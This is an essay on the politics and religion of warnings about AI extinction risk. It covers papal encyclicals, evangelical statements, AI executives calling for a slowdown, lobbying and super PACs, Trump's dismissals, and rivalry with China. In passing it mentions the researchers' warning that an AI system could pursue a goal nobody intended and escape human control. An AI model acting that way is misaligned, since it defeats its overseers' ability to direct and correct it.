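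Party cues are one possible reason. President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down, and Republicans may have followed him, while Democrats may have become more suspicious of an industry he supports. Identity-protective reasoning would begin this way, as people learn which answer belongs to their side. But Trump's position cannot explain why conservatives' concern about extinction stayed at its 2023 level instead of falling. Liberals' concern rose by 19 points over the same period.

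Conservatives have remained worried about AI. Most Republicans, like most Democrats, told AP-NORC that the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. On climate change, by contrast, the parties moved apart largely because Republicans abandoned a view that most of them had held.

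## Who endorses and who resists warnings about AI

Churches led much of the resistance to evolution but have not led resistance to warnings about AI. The Catholic Church and some prominent American evangelicals take the danger seriously, although most religious statements are more about dignity, work and war than about extinction. Opposition comes mainly from the White House, investors and companies that profit from rapid development. Several heads of AI companies warn that the systems they are still building could cause a catastrophe. Most opponents object to slowing development, but President Trump also calls the danger a hoax. There is little evidence so far on how these disputes affect public opinion.

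### The Catholic Church

The Catholic Church made no general statement on evolution until 91 years after the *Origin*, but it addressed the risk of extinction from AI less than two years after leading researchers signed their one-sentence warning. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on AI that Pope Francis approved, acknowledges researchers' fear of an "existential risk" to whole regions or even to humanity, and calls for "serious attention" to it.

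This passage, from a discussion of warfare, starts with autonomous weapons and argues that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of mass destruction. The next paragraph gives priority to a different danger, that malicious people will misuse AI, because AI "is an extension of human power" like any other tool. This view fits poorly with researchers' usual warning, in which a system pursues a goal that nobody intended. Someone who regards AI only as a tool may overlook that danger because they will be looking for malicious users.

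Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, went further by devoting his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026), to AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares this with what Francis did for climate change a decade earlier. Leo listened to scientists, engineers, politicians, parents and teachers before writing the encyclical. According to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a report from the American bishops' conference (USCCB), some of them worried about future generations and increasingly autonomous weapons.

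The encyclical called for strong regulation and a slowdown, as Winfield reports in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not ‘fake news’*, so Leo asked for restraint about four months before the heads of the AI companies did. *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* (Wysocki, 2026) also notes that Leo was discussing a pause long before September.

Extinction is only one of Pope Leo XIV's concerns about AI. *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in August he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI threatened the family. He gave his clearest answer on extinction on 28 September, when a journalist on the papal plane asked whether AI might wipe out humanity. He replied that he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take the experts'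 concerns seriously, according to *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (Mares, 2026). *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he urged people to look for ways to stop AI from ever becoming able to "destroy humanity".

Leo gave no probability. Like most AI researchers, he accepts that the danger is real enough to study and act on, without claiming that a catastrophe is likely.

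### Evangelical, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist statements

The Southern Baptist Convention, which still rejects human evolution, passed a resolution on AI in June 2023. The resolution asked governments and companies to develop and regulate the technology with great care, affirmed that human dignity comes from God, and encouraged Christians to help shape AI instead of fearing it or embracing it uncritically. It did not discuss extinction or loss of control.

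In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two evangelical pastors who had advised Trump, wrote him an open letter about AI that directly addressed loss of control. They wanted the United States to move quickly on powerful tools that could cure diseases and solve practical problems, but they opposed building autonomous machines smarter than people that nobody knew how to control. Many safety researchers hold a similar position. The letter represented its signatories, however, not a denomination.

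The best-known interfaith statement on AI is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life launched with Microsoft, IBM and others in 2020. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023, and Buddhist leaders were among those who signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024. Its principles for designing and using AI are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The Rome Call does not mention the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, although a reliable system would presumably not do so.

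These statements do not show what ordinary believers think. A 2023 survey by Barna, a Christian polling company, found American Christians somewhat less hopeful about AI than other Americans, but people can be less hopeful for many reasons. No representative survey seems to have compared belief in an AI catastrophe across religions, as Pew has done for belief in evolution.

### Doctrine and the danger

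Human evolution contradicted specific Christian beliefs about Adam and the creation of species, whereas an AI catastrophe would not contradict Genesis in the same way. The closest conflict is with belief in human uniqueness, because the warnings are usually about machines that outperform people intellectually.

The Vatican had already addressed this difficulty in *Antiqua et Nova*, which distinguishes performing intellectual tasks from thinking and denies that AI can think. According to the document, human intelligence belongs to a whole person with a body, a soul and relationships, so a machine that passes every test still lacks it. Popes made a similar distinction about evolution when they allowed that the human body had animal ancestors but insisted that God created the soul. A Catholic can therefore believe that AI might kill everyone without believing that it has a mind.

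The doctrine of providence, that God governs history, may be a greater obstacle. In 2019 the Southern Baptists' public policy agency published an evangelical statement of principles on AI. It predicted that AI would surpass many human abilities, but said Christians need not fear the future because nothing people create can thwart God's plan or replace humanity as his image-bearers. Someone could conclude from this that God would never permit human extinction. John Shimkus, a Republican congressman, made a similar argument about climate change in 2009, quoting God's promise to Noah and saying that the Earth would end only when God chose.

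Christians can believe that God governs history and still guard against harm, as they do when they lock their doors or oppose nuclear war. Warnings about AI are also consistent with older religious teaching about pride and idolatry. The Vatican cautioned that people who treat AI as something greater than themselves risk making it a substitute for God. Churches can therefore endorse the warnings without giving up a central belief. It was much harder for them to accept human evolution on those terms when naturalists first proposed it.

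Their endorsement may not persuade many people. American Catholics accept evolution at the same rate as other Americans, despite their Church's clear ruling. Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment is a closer comparison. In *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (2016), Nan Li and colleagues compared surveys from before and after its publication and found no general rise in climate concern among people who had heard of it. Knowing of the encyclical was associated with more concern among liberals and less among conservatives. Conservative Catholics also tended to rate the pope as less credible on the subject. If Leo's disagreement with Trump has the same effect, it will widen the political division over AI without raising overall concern.

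### Company leaders who warn and build

The public debate over evolution had no equivalent of the AI companies, whose leaders warn of a danger they themselves create. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. He thought that even an extra year or two, if spent on making AI safer, could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, supported him within days. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no company had solved safety well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer".

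A company that slows AI development alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, and it barely reduces the total danger because the rivals carry on. If every company slows down together, each keeps roughly its present position. So a chief executive can sincerely want a slowdown and still release a new model every few months. A company could also use the same reasoning as an excuse for doing nothing.

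For this reason, the employees who signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to help. Experts interviewed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said companies want an outside body to verify that everyone has slowed down.

Other companies disagree. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told CBS News in September that he agreed with Trump that safety fears were overblown. Nvidia sells chips to most of the competing companies, so a race between them helps its sales and a joint slowdown would hurt them. When the pope heard that Huang had announced a way to put guardrails into some models, he remarked that Huang also wanted no limits or government regulation.

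### Whether the warnings are marketing

Many people suspect that AI companies warn of catastrophe for commercial gain. Some think the warnings are advertising, because a system that could end the world must be extremely powerful and therefore worth buying or investing in. Others think the warnings are meant to bring about regulation that large companies can afford but small competitors cannot.

Company lobbying provides the best evidence for the suspicion. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that feared its own technology should welcome audits, unless it had a specific objection to the proposal. Bores is not neutral, because a political committee with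 AI industry backers made him its first target when he ran for Congress. But other people can check his claims about lobbying.

In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, safety researcher Daniel Filan compares the AI companies to three giant oil companies founded by people deeply worried about climate change. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the danger of AI, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to the same article. This history makes the founders look inconsistent, but it is evidence against the advertising theory, because they were worried before they had anything to sell.

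Several other facts fit poorly with the idea that the warnings are advertising. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that the alarm of September 2026 sent share prices down. The alarm also made the companies a target for the president. Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems so that they could check its safety measures and report incidents. In February 2026 it also gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation, although this donation is consistent with the second version of the suspicion, since a leading company may benefit from rules that burden its competitors.

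The pope also seems to have rejected the suspicion when he said the concerns were not "fake news" meant to bring "financial or some other kind of benefit". But his sentence was garbled, and he may have been accusing the sceptics of seeking a benefit.

Marketing does not easily explain why researchers resign in protest, or why academics with nothing to sell give the same warnings about AI. It is more reasonable to suspect marketing when a company's lobbyists oppose the safeguards that its leaders say they want. Even then, a warning that serves the company's interests can still be true.

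People who regard the warnings as advertising may discount what researchers say. Pollsters do not seem to have measured how common this belief is or whether it reduces concern.

### Campaigners for restraint

Few people campaign for a slowdown, and they often disagree about how to get one. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. For years most safety advocates preferred private meetings with officials and researchers, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence.

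Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, wants people who warn of extinction from AI to join forces with people who are worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He argues that many people have these worries, and that all of them stem from a few powerful, unaccountable executives. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that such a broad movement would drop extinction from its agenda. A law against building a data centre near a school might satisfy most of its members without making superintelligence any safer.

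Leicht's worry is realistic, because a coalition usually pursues what most of its members want. But a 2025 poll by the group Seismic found that extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group it examined, so campaigners against AI risk have little popular support to lose. Opponents of teaching evolution in the 1920s could draw on congregations that met every week and already shared their beliefs, while these campaigners have no comparable organisation.

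Violence could also damage their cause. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about human extinction from AI and posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Many social media users applauded it, but they are not a representative sample of the public, and the attack's effect on wider opinion is unknown.

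### Money in the midterms

The largest organised effort against strict AI regulation has been Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. By spring 2026 it had reported raising over $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million, according to Transformer. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave his own money, but his support makes it harder to take OpenAI's requests for restraint at face value.

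The network wants national rules that favour innovation in place of separate state laws. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm, has dismissed efforts to publicise AI risk as "propaganda" paid for by "unaccountable dark money". Safety campaigners do have wealthy donors, but his complaint applies at least as well to his own side.

The strategy follows that of Fairshake, a group of committees that the cryptocurrency industry funded. Fairshake spent more than $130 million in the 2024 elections, mostly on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Such a campaign can work without changing anybody's mind about the technology, as long as politicians fear that a rich committee will attack them over something else if they support regulation. The oil industry's campaign, by contrast, tried to make ordinary people doubt the science.

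The results of the November 2026 midterms cannot show how much the money achieved. A committee can improve its record by supporting candidates who would have won anyway, and its greatest success may be scaring a legislator out of introducing a bill. It is also too soon for careful studies comparing similar contests with and without the spending. In polls, most voters preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails, so there is no sign that the network made its position popular.

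### Trump's objections

Trump is the most powerful opponent of the warnings. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, he posted about AI six times on social media. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", likened it to the "Global Warming Scam", and accused opponents of AI and data centres of taking part in a "SICK conspiracy". He also argued that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president.

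He repeated the comparison with climate change at the United Nations eight days later. Trump said the people who now predict an AI catastrophe are the same ones who said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, points out that the 2018 United Nations report Trump had in mind warned that the world could pass 1.5°C of warming in about 12 years, not that everyone would die. Scientists now expect warming to pass that level within the next few years. Even if the prediction had been real, a false alarm about the climate would not show that AI was safe.

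In the same speech, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. But he also said "we have to be careful", as Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*.

Trump's administration has been more cautious than his posts. In the two months before late July, officials restricted the release of several advanced models. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own, according to Nolan. These restrictions show that the government will slow down a company when it sees a threat to national security. They are not evidence that officials fear extinction, because export controls exist mainly to keep dangerous abilities from foreign governments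 and criminals. Trump also planned to have dinner with Amodei in late September and to meet him and other technology executives at the White House.

Other leaders sounded more worried. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for responsible pacing of AI, and a UN scientific panel described a small but real chance of catastrophic and irreversible harm. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, preferred cooperation to either competing or slowing down, while Emmanuel Macron of France focused on protecting children. Henry Hoffmann, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Borenstein that Trump and Guterres both "push people to pick a team". He accused one of turning AI into science fiction and the other of treating it as a non-issue. Hoffmann is probably right that both push people to take sides, but Guterres is less misleading because he was relying on a scientific report.

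### Competition with China

The main American argument against slowing down is that China would not slow down too, and it can be made even if the danger is real. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China took the lead, "then nothing else matters".

This argument depends on the premises that China would continue if the United States slowed down, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk of racing. Someone who thinks the race carries a 10% chance of killing everyone could accept the first premise and reject the second, because China would gain nothing from winning if nobody survived.

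China's response in September gave some support to the first premise. Its foreign ministry accused the American executives of "fearmongering" and linked their proposals to Cold War thinking. China had some reason for suspicion, because Amodei also warned in his essay that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Trump says the United States is ahead, and a slowdown that kept every country in its current position would preserve that lead.

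Chinese officials' fears about AI are mainly about national security. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in an article that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, according to RTL Today. He singled out the hacking abilities of two American models and called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". These fears give the government reason both to want limits on AI and to avoid falling behind other countries.

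*Pacing the Frontier*, a TechRadar article that shares its title with the July statement, quotes the security specialist John Strand, who compares AI development to the nuclear arms race. He argues that one side will slow down only if it believes the other will too. The Soviet Union and the United States eventually limited their weapons and used inspections and satellites to check for cheating. Checking AI development would be harder in some ways, because code is easier to hide than a missile.

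### Divisions within the parties

Republicans do not all agree with Trump on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from his main budget bill, although many senators were concerned about their states' powers, not extinction. That September, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed that companies submit advanced systems to the government for testing, including for loss of control. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it.

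Democrats are also divided. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed a bill that would have made companies take precautions against catastrophic harm. A year later he signed a weaker law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, met two of the most pessimistic writers on superintelligence in February 2026. But a former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington regard effective altruists as "the devil". Effective altruism is a charitable movement that funded much early safety research.

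These disagreements make AI different from climate change in the 2020s, where a politician's party usually predicts their position. The disagreements may not last, because Republicans who oppose Trump on a prominent issue risk losing their next primary, and his posts have made AI much more prominent.

### Effects on belief and policy

Opponents of a slowdown differ in whether they dispute the danger as well.

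| Who | View of the danger | View of slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Leo XIV | Experts' concerns deserve serious attention | Supports it |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Serious | Supports it, with outside checks |
| Scott Bessent, US Treasury | Did not dispute it in his remarks | Opposes it because of China |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Overblown | Opposes government limits, according to the pope |
| Donald Trump | A "hoax", though people should be careful | Opposes it |

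Opposition to the belief itself most resembles the campaigns against evolution and climate science. It could persuade Trump's supporters that the danger is imaginary or teach them that worrying about it is disloyal. The evidence for either effect is weak so far. The share of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity was almost the same in September 2026 as in 2023. Trump might have prevented a rise like the one among liberals, but polls cannot show what conservatives would have thought if he had kept quiet.

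Opposition to restraints on AI can leave belief in the warnings unchanged. A voter can agree with Bessent that the United States must keep racing and still fear the outcome. Support for restraint would then fall while the public remained worried.

However, people who dislike a policy can come to doubt the problem it is meant to solve. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay told Americans about a possible remedy for climate change, then asked whether they agreed with a scientific forecast of rising temperatures. Among Republicans, 22% agreed when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. Democrats' answers hardly differed. The sample was small, but the result suggests that Republicans might become more sceptical of AI risk if they associate it with strict regulation or an international treaty.

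Nobody seems to have tested this with AI. Researchers could randomly assign people to read Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, Bessent's argument about China or an unrelated text. They could then ask, as separate questions, whether the danger is real and whether companies should slow down. They would need to ask again several months later, since reading one article may temporarily change people's answers without changing their beliefs.
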